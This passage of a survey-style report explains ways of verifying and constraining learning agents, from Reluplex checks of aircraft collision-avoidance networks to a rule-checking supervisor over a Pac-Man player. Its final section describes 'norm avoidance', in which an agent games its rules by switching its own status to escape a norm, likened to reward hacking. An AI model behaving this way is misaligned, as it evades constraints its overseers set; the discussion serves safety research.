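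Their alternative uses neural networks and replaces the proof with a test. They first train a reference policy that puts ethics ahead of the task, then search for the lowest weight at which newly trained agents achieve an ethical return within a set tolerance of the reference policy's. In their game, five agents gather apples to survive, and the efficient ones can donate apples to the others. The game has more than 10⁶⁴ states. The search chose a weight of 2.5 for a version with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for a version with four.

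The researchers ran the resulting policies for 2,000 episodes. All five agents survived in 100% of episodes in the first version and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% for agents trained without ethical rewards. This is good evidence that the weights work in this game, but it is only experimental. Designing each environment also took seven training runs.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach and its proofs to several values in order of priority. In its example, an autonomous vehicle learned different behaviour depending on how the researchers ranked safety, comfort and achievement. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that achievement, which represents the agent's own objective, counts as an ethical value here.

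### Verification throughout development

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using formal checks from the start of a system's development. They build on "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues that language models should learn values alongside their other abilities instead of in a later stage of training. Drechsler and Plump would add explicit properties that a computer can check, such as "never endanger human life", and give each one a priority.

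The program compares two actions at the highest priority level where they break different numbers of properties, and prefers the one that breaks fewer at that level. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. A truthful answer would endanger a life, breaking a property with priority 100, while a lie would break truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program chooses the lie without anyone having to write an exception to the rule against lying. Designers can also mark a property as hard. The program then rejects any action that breaks it if an alternative breaks no hard property. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the properties don't settle the matter, so that a person can decide.

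This is close to the way ETHAN ranks an aircraft's plans. Drechsler and Plump's new suggestion is to turn the results into training examples, include them in the training objective, use them to filter actions, or build harder exercises from cases where properties conflict.

The evidence so far is a small C program and five worked examples. A person labels each action in advance with yes-or-no facts, such as whether it discloses private information. The examples show how the ranking works, but Drechsler and Plump trained no model, so the examples don't show that these checks would change what a system learns. Like ETHAN's ranking, the labels don't account for how likely a breach is.

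Drechsler and Plump accept that their guarantees depend on the labels and the predicted consequences. They think verifying the internals of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current techniques, and suggest writing specifications for narrower parts, such as the model's use of tools and memory.

### Where the model of the world comes from

All these guarantees depend on an accurate model of the world. The drone's model is exact because its designers invented the city and the wind. A hospital would have to estimate its figures. If it saw 10 blocked patients in 100 trips on the short route, the true chance of blocking a patient could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. At 18%, the duty would allow the short route on only about 24% of trips instead of 44%.

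Repair makes this problem worse because, by design, it leaves the policy at the limit. If the robot takes the short route on 44% of trips and the true chance of blocking a patient there is 11% instead of 10%, the overall chance is 5.4% and the robot violates the duty. A robot that always takes the long route would comply even if the true chance on that route were five times the estimate.

The cartpole model had a different weakness. Its 50,000 states came from recorded runs in which a random policy controlled the cart, so they only approximate the original system. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report how long the checks took, but they don't compare the calculated probabilities with the original system's behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the checker can handle a model of this size, but not how far to trust its answers.

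A model can also omit a fact that matters. In one experiment, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allowed the drone to fly over the playground if it visited a checkpoint where staff inspected its cargo. Policies that visited the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40, compared with almost 120 for those that avoided the playground. They scored lower because the model's states didn't record whether the drone had already been to the checkpoint, so the drone couldn't change its behaviour afterwards. If the states had included that fact, visiting the checkpoint would have been the better choice. Adding facts makes a model more realistic, but each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

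The size of a system already seriously limits what can be checked. A checker that lists states one by one cannot handle Mayoral-Macau's apple game, or even the crude map of the delivery robot's surroundings, because both have far too many states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) concludes that formal checks of temporal properties become intractable when a system has many variables or must run for a long time.

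Marzari and colleagues explain that a verifier can use a conservative approximation instead of exact probabilities. The approximation covers everything the real system might do and some things it wouldn't. For the delivery robot, this could mean using 18% for the short route. But these approximations often grow looser with each step, until the verifier can no longer rule out a violation even when the policy is safe.

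A verifier can also check the network's output over a whole range of inputs without a model of the world, as researchers have done for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. This method checks only one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as small errors accumulate.

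## Verifying the neural networks of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Much of the research on verifying neural networks grew out of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system periodically issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees.

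The designers computed the advisories by solving a type of MDP that allows for imperfect information, and stored the resulting scores in a table. The table is more than 2 GB, too large for the computers on existing aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks of this kind performed as well as the table in simulation.

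However, simulation covers only a sample of the possible inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work couldn't prove there were no faults. They built a solver, also called Reluplex, to check whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Turning a rule into conditions on inputs and outputs

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possibilities).

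A property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. One of Katz and colleagues' properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead.
- The headings differ by at least 3.10 radians, which means they are almost exactly opposite.
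- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If the solver shows that there is none, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs that meet the conditions.

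Two aircraft this close and this fast meet in less than a second. The property therefore rules out an all-clear in obvious danger, but a network that satisfies it could still advise a turn too late.

### Splitting the cases of each unit

Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged (the unit is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is inactive). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm can decide whether a counterexample exists for that combination of states. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

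A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Let the input be x, and let the units and the output be

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose x lies between −1 and 2, and the property is that y never exceeds 2.

1. Start with bounds. The largest possible a is 2 and the largest possible b is 1, so y is at most 3. This doesn't settle the question, because a reaches 2 only when x is 2, and b reaches 1 only when x is −1.
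2. Assume that the first unit is active, so x is between 0 and 2. Then −x is never positive, b is 0, and y equals x, which is at most 2.
3. Assume that the first unit is inactive, so x is between −1 and 0. Then a is 0 and y equals −x, which is at most 1.

The property holds in both cases. Two units have four combinations of states, but one split was enough because the bounds on x also fixed the second unit's state. If the limit were 1.5 instead of 2, the active case would contain counterexamples, such as x = 1.8.

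Reluplex is designed to avoid splitting. It assigns a trial value to every quantity, temporarily allows these values to break the ReLU rule, and corrects them one by one. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a similar two-unit network by looking for an input x between 0 and 1 that gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. The solver raises y to 0.5, which requires a to be 0.5, which in turn requires x to be 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5, so its output stays at 0. All the values are now consistent, so the solver has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting either unit.

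On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the networks, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The table shows six of the properties.

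| Property | Networks | Result | Total time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
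| If the intruder is near and ahead to the right, the advisory is "strong left", even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they sometimes continue a turn when the intruder is far away, which Katz and colleagues report is acceptable. The property was wrong, much like the smart home's specification. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a real fault, a discrepancy between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

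Reluplex also checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter an advisory. At one test point, it found a change of 0.05 that altered the advisory and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could.

These results have two limitations. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units. Reluplex also rounds numbers to save time. The researchers added safeguards against rounding errors, but acknowledge that these don't guarantee correct answers.

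### Network verification in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The problems still include the ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days to check. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each.

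The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, or 94%. It calculates bounds layer by layer, as in the first step of the two-unit example, and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. It runs these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor.

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and its properties cover changes to as few as one or as many as all 150,528 of its input values. Like most properties for image networks, these are local robustness properties, which require the answer to stay the same when a given picture changes slightly. Other properties require an output to stay within a range or to rise when a particular input rises.

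Even local robustness takes a lot of computation to prove. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easier to certify. One of them classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and robust for only 66.0%. Another 6.6% of the checks reached a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but it is much harder to check a claim that none exists. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check, and a certifying body would have good reason to require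 them too.

### Verifying the network and the aircraft together

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Engineers call this a closed loop, because each advisory changes the inputs for the next one. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that a guarantee of safety must account for how the aircraft move, and demonstrates such proofs on notional collision-avoidance systems.

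*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) applies closed-loop analysis to the early ACAS Xu networks, working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. The system was unsafe even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. This doesn't contradict the properties that Reluplex proved, because none of them guaranteed that the aircraft would avoid a collision.

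Closed-loop verification is a smaller field. Its 2026 competition had four tools and 12 problems, according to *ARCH26* (2026), the proceedings of a verification workshop. The difficulty that Marzari and colleagues describe also affects closed-loop calculations, because approximations tend to grow looser with each step.

One way around this is a proof by induction, as in the VNN-COMP problem set cersyve. Each problem combines the controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate, which is a network trained to identify safe states, into a single network. The verifier checks that every state the certificate classifies as safe respects the system's limits, and that the next state is also classified as safe. If both are true, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe for any number of steps. However, the systems in this set are small, with two to six numbers describing the state.

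These proofs also depend on the equations of motion. In another problem set by Ladner and colleagues, a small neural network approximates a drone's equations, so a proof applies to the approximate model of the drone.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A designer can avoid verifying a large network by using a simpler model in its place. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the intruder is closer than 2,000 feet, and the answers lead to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present an algorithm called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate an existing policy, usually a neural network:

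1. The network controls the system, and VIPER records each state and the network's action.
2. VIPER trains a tree to predict those actions.
3. The tree takes control, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. VIPER adds these records to the old ones, trains a new tree and repeats the process. It keeps the best tree.

The third step is important because an imperfect tree soon reaches states that the network would have avoided. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, also included this step but gave every mistake the same weight. VIPER gives more weight to states where the worst action would greatly reduce future reward. For the hospital delivery robot, it would favour states where a stretcher is approaching over states where the corridor is empty. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that achieved the highest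 possible score. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of the game, so they could not prove that this tree always won. They instead built a simpler version in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. A tree with 31 nodes got a perfect score in 50 test games, but using a solver called Z3, the researchers found that it could still lose. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They tried adding a condition at the top of the tree and, separately, making the paddle slightly longer. With Z3, they proved that the tree never loses with either change, and each check took less than five seconds.

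The original network didn't have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had others. The proof applies only to the tree, so the tree has to control the deployed system.

They also verified a controller for the cartpole task. A tree with only three nodes was enough, and Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stayed up. The proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses simplified equations of motion.

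The trees lost little performance in these experiments, but they sometimes had to be large. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, VIPER needed 31 nodes to score 0, 127 to score 20 and 769 to score 21. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, its 9,757-node tree scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

Later work suggests that some of this drawback comes from imitation. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through a deep tree, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. A tree that is easy to verify may therefore do little to help a nurse understand why the robot stopped.

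### Rules that a network's inputs can't express

These methods work well for a rule such as "turn left if an intruder is near". Katz and colleagues proved a version in which "near" means 2,000 to 7,000 feet away and the intruder is 8 to 23 degrees to the right of straight ahead. Because distance and direction are inputs to the network and "strong left" is one of its outputs, an engineer can write the rule as a few inequalities. A pilot can then judge whether the numbers are sensible.

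The rule "Do not humiliate the patient" is harder to verify. If the delivery robot's network receives a colour camera image of only 52 by 52 pixels, its input consists of 8,112 numbers, and nobody knows how to write limits on them that pick out the images of a humiliated patient. A single image may not even contain enough information to tell. A patient whose visitors are laughing could be enjoying a joke or being humiliated by it, depending on what somebody said a minute earlier. A closed-loop proof would be harder still, because it would need a model of how patients react to the robot, and no equations of motion exist for that.

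Replacing the network with a decision tree would not remove a hospital robot's dependence on a detector for inputs such as "patient is humiliated". VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the image, and Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems.

Researchers have tried to make the ranges they verify reflect meaning by building them around example sentences. In a VNN-COMP problem set called safeNLP, Marco Casadio and colleagues verify small networks that classify sentences for chatbots, including medical ones. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30 numbers. They then alter the sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as changing words or paraphrasing it, and find the smallest box that contains all the versions. The verifier checks whether the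 network gives every point in the box the same label.

A hospital could collect remarks that patients find humiliating and verify a filter for them in this way. The proof would cover rewordings that fall inside the boxes, but a new insult could easily fall outside them. The proof would also depend on the language model's numbers and the original labels, which it would not verify.

Some ethical rules can be stated in terms of a network's inputs and outputs. If the robot measures its distance from people, a verifier can check that the network never commands more than walking speed within two metres of them. The 2026 competition's new format can also express properties that compare two runs of the same network. A hospital could use such a property to check that two patients who differ only in age receive the same priority, if age is an input.

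A hospital could also break humiliation down into narrower rules, such as never entering while a curtain is closed or never announcing a diagnosis when visitors are present. Each rule can be verified if the network receives the relevant facts, but a robot could obey them all and still humiliate somebody in a way nobody had anticipated.

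## A rule checker over a learned Pac-Man player

A hospital could also leave the robot's network unverified and check each action against written rules just before the robot takes it. The network keeps doing the job it learned, and people can read and change the rules without retraining the network. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) built such a checker, which they call a normative supervisor, for an agent that plays the video game Pac-Man.

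Pac-Man moves through a maze, eats food pellets and dies if it meets one of two ghosts. After it eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade this, as Noothigattu's team had done, and called the result vegan Pac-Man. But the ban here is a written rule outside the agent, not a learned penalty, and the policy still assigns 200 points to eating a scared ghost.

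### From a game position to a list of permitted moves

The supervisor runs before every move:

1. The agent's software lists the possible moves, the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whether each ghost is scared.
2. A translator turns this information into logical facts and adds the rules that bear on the position.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves are obligatory or forbidden.
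4. The supervisor passes on the moves that comply, and the agent takes the one with the highest learned value.

Like Winfield's consequence engine, the supervisor filters the options before the agent chooses, but it applies rules instead of running a simulation.

Pac-Man can only go north, south, east or west, or stop, so a ban on eating ghosts doesn't directly match any of its actions. The researchers connect the ban to these actions with constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another in a given context. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one square of where Pac-Man would end up. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021), which presented the first version of the system, calls this a "cautious" model because the ghost moves at random and may go elsewhere.

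A hospital could use constitutive norms to define words such as "humiliate", which nobody can express as limits on camera pixels. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a norm that opening a particular file counts as violating a patient's privacy. Somebody still has to write each norm. The Pac-Man supervisor gets exact positions from the game, but Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex settings its reasoning will be only as accurate as the agent's perception.

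### Rules that give way to other rules

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which one rule can override another. Suppose the delivery robot has three rules:

1. If the curtain around a bed is closed, the robot must not enter.
2. If the robot is carrying an urgent dose, it may enter.
3. If the patient is in isolation, the robot must not enter. This rule takes priority over rule 2.

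To prove that the robot must not enter, the prover first finds an applicable rule that supports the ban. It then checks that every opposing rule either doesn't apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. When the curtain is closed and the dose isn't urgent, the ban holds. An urgent dose triggers rule 2, which blocks the ban without creating a duty to enter. If the patient is also in isolation, rule 3 defeats rule 2 and the ban holds again. People can trace each step, so a nurse could find out which rule kept the robot outside.

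Such exceptions let a duty be overridden in some circumstances but not others. Knoks and Slavkovik found that agents with a fixed order of moral rewards lack this flexibility.

Sometimes every move breaks a rule. The supervisor then takes each move in turn, assumes that it is obligatory, and computes

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The rule checker forwards the move with the highest score, or all the tied moves if there is a tie. The researchers took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands in the Vedas. But the score treats all rules as equally important, so a hospital robot might break the rule against injuring a patient to avoid breaking two rules about noise and parking.

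### Results with different rules

The researchers trained a policy for 250 games and tested it for 1,000 games with each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | About 1,740 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, 790 orange |
| Vegan, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
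| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then eat any ghost | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then eat only that colour | 90.6% | 1,216 | 68 |

The vegan rule prevented almost all ghost-eating and hardly affected the share of games won. The average score fell by about 400 points, mostly because Pac-Man no longer earned points for ghosts. Noothigattu's agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game, but that is only three ghosts in 100 games, too few to show which method is better.

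The supervisor worked best with a second policy the researchers trained, which couldn't distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones and therefore avoided both. This policy ate about 67 ghosts in 1,000 games without the supervisor and 20 with it.

When no move complies, the supervisor records the position and the available moves. In nearly all the recorded violations, Pac-Man was caught between two scared ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues then went through the possible layouts and proved that Pac-Man has no compliant move in only two cases: between two ghosts in a passage or corner, and in a dead end with a ghost at the exit. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it can't keep Pac-Man out of these traps.

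The records also revealed a gap in the rules. In an early test of 100 games with a less well-trained policy, vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue ghost without breaking any rule. Both had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the game turned the ghost blue before determining which of them was eaten. The researchers added a rule to keep away from power pellets when a ghost is near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. A better-trained policy ate none in 1,000 games even without the new rule, so testing only that policy would probably have missed the gap.

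Pac-Man can win without eating a power pellet, but it lost most games when the rules forbade eating the pellets. This is because the policy doesn't take the rules into account. If the policy's top-ranked move is forbidden, Pac-Man makes the second-ranked move, which may be to stop. The policy can then rank the same forbidden move first on the next turn, so Pac-Man stays where it is until a ghost catches it. A delivery robot could get stuck in the same way at the entrance to a forbidden corridor. When the ban covered the areas around the pellets, Pac-Man couldn't reach some of its food and lost every game.

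The last two sets of rules in the table permit some ghost-eating after a first violation. Pac-Man broke the ban 55 and 57 times under these rules, compared with at most about 43 times under the plain vegan rule. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points taught the agent to get into positions where it had to eat a ghost. That is plausible, but differences of 12 and 14 in 1,000 games could easily be due to chance.

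On a laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most to check a position. Finding the least bad move took 45.6 milliseconds on average. These times are short enough for a slow robot, but the game rarely needed more than 50 rules, and a hospital might need many more.

### Shields

The supervisor reasons afresh before every move, whereas engineers compute a shield before the agent starts work. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe shields built from linear temporal logic (LTL), a temporal logic that describes sequences of states. A probabilistic shield takes four steps:

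1. Engineers write a specification, such as "the robot never blocks a patient".
2. They build a simplified MDP of the surroundings, including how other people or machines behave.
3. Software calculates, for each state and action, the probability of an eventual violation.
4. The shield blocks the actions for which this probability is too high.

Some specifications depend on the past, such as "after visiting the isolation ward, never enter another ward". Software can translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the facts about each state and tracks what has happened so far. Combining the automaton with the MDP adds the kind of memory that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone lacked.

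The shield can offer the agent only safe actions, as the normative supervisor does, or it can let the agent choose and then replace an unsafe choice.

Engineers also have to decide what probability is too high, and one option is to compare each action with the safest one available. Suppose the delivery robot's shield blocks any action that is more than five times as risky as the safest. The short route is ten times as risky as the long one, so the shield blocks it. If building work closes the long route, the short route becomes the safest and the shield allows it, even though its 10% chance of blocking a patient is twice the hospital's limit. A fixed limit of 5% would rule out the short route in both cases, so the dose would not arrive when the long route was closed.

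A relative limit also depends on which actions are compared. If the robot can wait without any risk of blocking a patient, the lowest risk is zero. The limit of five times that risk is also zero, so the shield would block both routes and the robot would never leave.

Because a shield takes later moves into account, it might have kept Pac-Man out of the passages where the ghosts trapped it. The supervisor ignores probabilities, so it treats a move that might lead to eating a ghost like one that certainly will. But a shield needs a model of how the ghosts move, whereas the supervisor needs only their current positions. People can also change the supervisor's rules while the agent is running, whereas engineers would have to compute a new shield.

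### Duties that begin with a violation

Neufeld and colleagues prove that no LTL formula can fully represent an obligation. Suppose a formula F represented the duty to stop at a red light, and was true of exactly those journeys that comply with it. Then "not F" would have to represent the absence of that duty, which is a permission to keep going. Nobody can violate a permission, so "not F" would be true of every journey. If the car stopped at every red light, F and "not F" would both be true, which is impossible.

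Engineers can still write a formula that describes compliant behaviour without representing the duty itself, such as "always, if the light is red, the car is stopped". Any exceptions must go into the condition. If ambulances may pass a red light in an emergency, the formula becomes "always, if the light is red and this is not an ambulance in an emergency, the car is stopped". The researchers wrote an algorithm that generates such formulas automatically. It runs the theorem prover on every combination of facts and produces a formula that rules out the combinations that break a norm.

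The method has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that apply only after another duty has been broken. In James Forrester's well-known example from 1984, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Similarly, a hospital might require that a robot must not block a stretcher, but if it does, it must back away and call a nurse.

An engineer could combine the two duties in one formula, "the robot never blocks a stretcher, and whenever it blocks one, it backs away". Once the robot has blocked a stretcher, the first half is false, so the whole formula stays false for the rest of the journey, even if the robot backs away. A shield that only calculates the probability of breaking this formula therefore rates backing away no better than staying put.

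The normative supervisor can handle such duties. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They applied it to a recorded position with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the northwest, where every available action broke the vegan rule. Going west or east also broke the added rule, but stopping broke only the vegan rule, so the supervisor recommended stopping. They worked through only this one position to show how the rule works, and did not measure how often it helps.

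Defeasible deontic logic can't express when a duty must be fulfilled. Neufeld acknowledges that the supervisor can't handle temporal obligations, which would include a duty to deliver a dose within ten minutes. A hospital with both kinds of duty would need more than either method offers alone. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic meets part of this need, since it could express what the drone ought to do after the wind blew it off course. Neufeld also credits Kasenberg and Scheutz with a temporal-logic method that resolves conflicts between norms, but it needs a known MDP.

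### Using the rules during training

If an agent learns about the rules during training, it can plan ahead to avoid breaking them. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads down a one-way street to a private road. A supervisor that checks one action at a time detects the problem only at the end of the street, when the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A car trained with the rules could have taken another route.

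In norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, the agent learns two sets of values, one for its task and one for the norms. The theorem prover checks each action during training, and an action that breaks any norm earns −1 on the norm score. The trained agent keeps the actions with the best expected norm score, then picks the one of those that is best for its task.

The two scores stay separate, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter. Designers don't have to find a large enough weight, which Rodriguez-Soto's method requires. The disadvantage is that no task can justify a violation. With a norm against blocking patients, the delivery robot would always take the long route, even if a patient urgently needed the dose.

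In the 2022 experiments, which used a smaller version of Pac-Man, the supervisor alone badly reduced the agent's wins and scores. Adding norm-guided training improved both, and the agent had fewer encounters in which it couldn't avoid a violation.

But norm-guided training originally failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld demonstrated this with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore and carries them to market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate, which means giving up its goods. The map forces it through one dangerous area. Fighting there breaks both norms and negotiating breaks only the first, but the penalty is −1 either way. The merchant learned to fight because fighting let it keep its goods.

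Neufeld's 2024 solution, violation counting, adds a step to the choice:

1. Keep the actions with the best expected norm score over the rest of the game.
2. Of these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Of these, take the action that is best for the task.

The merchant now gave up its goods. On another map, it could either enter a second dangerous area or avoid it and have to cross two more later. It entered, which reduced the total number of violations. A supervisor that checks one move at a time cannot plan this way.

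Neufeld proves that this policy minimizes the expected number of violations, with later violations counting for less. Each action that breaks any norms counts as one violation, no matter how many it breaks. An agent may therefore prefer one action that breaks five norms to two actions that break one each. Like Rodriguez-Soto's guarantee, the proof holds only if training fully succeeds.

The 2024 work also corrected how the supervisor recognises a violation. The earlier version checked for explicitly forbidden actions, which worked for "do not eat ghosts" but not for a duty that several actions could fulfil. For example, if both giving up goods and singing counted as negotiating, the old method made each obligatory and therefore forbade the other. The new version detects a violation when the prover can show that something is obligatory but can't show that it is the case.

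Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld calculates the number of violations in advance for each combination of relevant facts and actions. For the merchant game, building this table took 484 milliseconds, and using it cut the time for 3,000 training games from about 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds. Each new fact can double the size of the table, just as it can double the number of states in an MDP.

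Training with the rules is less transparent than using the supervisor. The finished policy holds only learned values, so a person can't see from it which norm led to a decision. Changing the norms also means retraining the agent. Neufeld suggests running the prover whenever a violation occurs and recording the result. This would identify the broken norm but wouldn't explain why the agent learned to break it.

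### Rules from several stakeholders

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) extends norm-guided training to cases where people disagree about exceptions. The thesis replaces Neufeld's supervisor with a "judge" made up of several "avatars", each a model of one stakeholder's views, such as a taxi company's or the police's. During training, the judge checks the result of each action and reports any violations to the agent, which learns separate values for violations and for its task, as in Neufeld's method.

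One of Alcaraz's examples is a norm that forbids vehicles from stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar contributes an exception for taxis, which need to let passengers in and out, but withdraws it for a taxi that is out of service. The police avatar withdraws the exception if there is a parking space nearby or the road is a high-speed one. The judge builds a graph of which arguments attack which and works out which survive. If a working taxi stops on a low-speed road with no parking nearby, the exception survives and the judge reports no violation. With a parking space nearby, the judge would report a violation because the police argument defeats the exception.

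When two arguments attack each other and nothing else settles the matter, the judge uses a fixed ranking of the stakeholders. Somebody must still decide whether the police outrank the company, but the method makes this decision visible.

Designers must supply the norms. Alcaraz adds an algorithm, ARIA, that learns the exceptions to them from behavioural data, because writing every exception by hand would take too long. But if many drivers in the data speed when they are late, ARIA could treat lateness as a valid exception. Neufeld raises a similar objection to agents that learn ethics from human demonstrations, since nobody has proposed a way to verify that the behaviour in the data is ethical. ARIA presents what it learns as a graph of arguments, so a person could at least find the exception for lateness and delete it.

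Alcaraz also lets an operator switch a norm on or off while the agent is in service. The agent trains with these switches, so it can adapt its behaviour immediately. But it can't follow a norm that was absent from its training, and an attacker who gained access to the switches could turn norms off. Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive norms without a switch.

### Agents that cancel their own norms

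Exceptions give an agent a new way to misbehave. If a taxi may stop on the road only while it is in service, an empty taxi could stop without breaking the norm by switching its status to "in service". Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects rewards in a way its designers didn't intend.

Alcaraz considers norm-guided agents especially prone to this problem. They look for the behaviour with the highest reward among those with the fewest violations, and cancelling a norm can greatly increase the reward without adding violations. A supervisor that checks one move at a time wouldn't prevent this, since each move complies with the rules in force at that moment.

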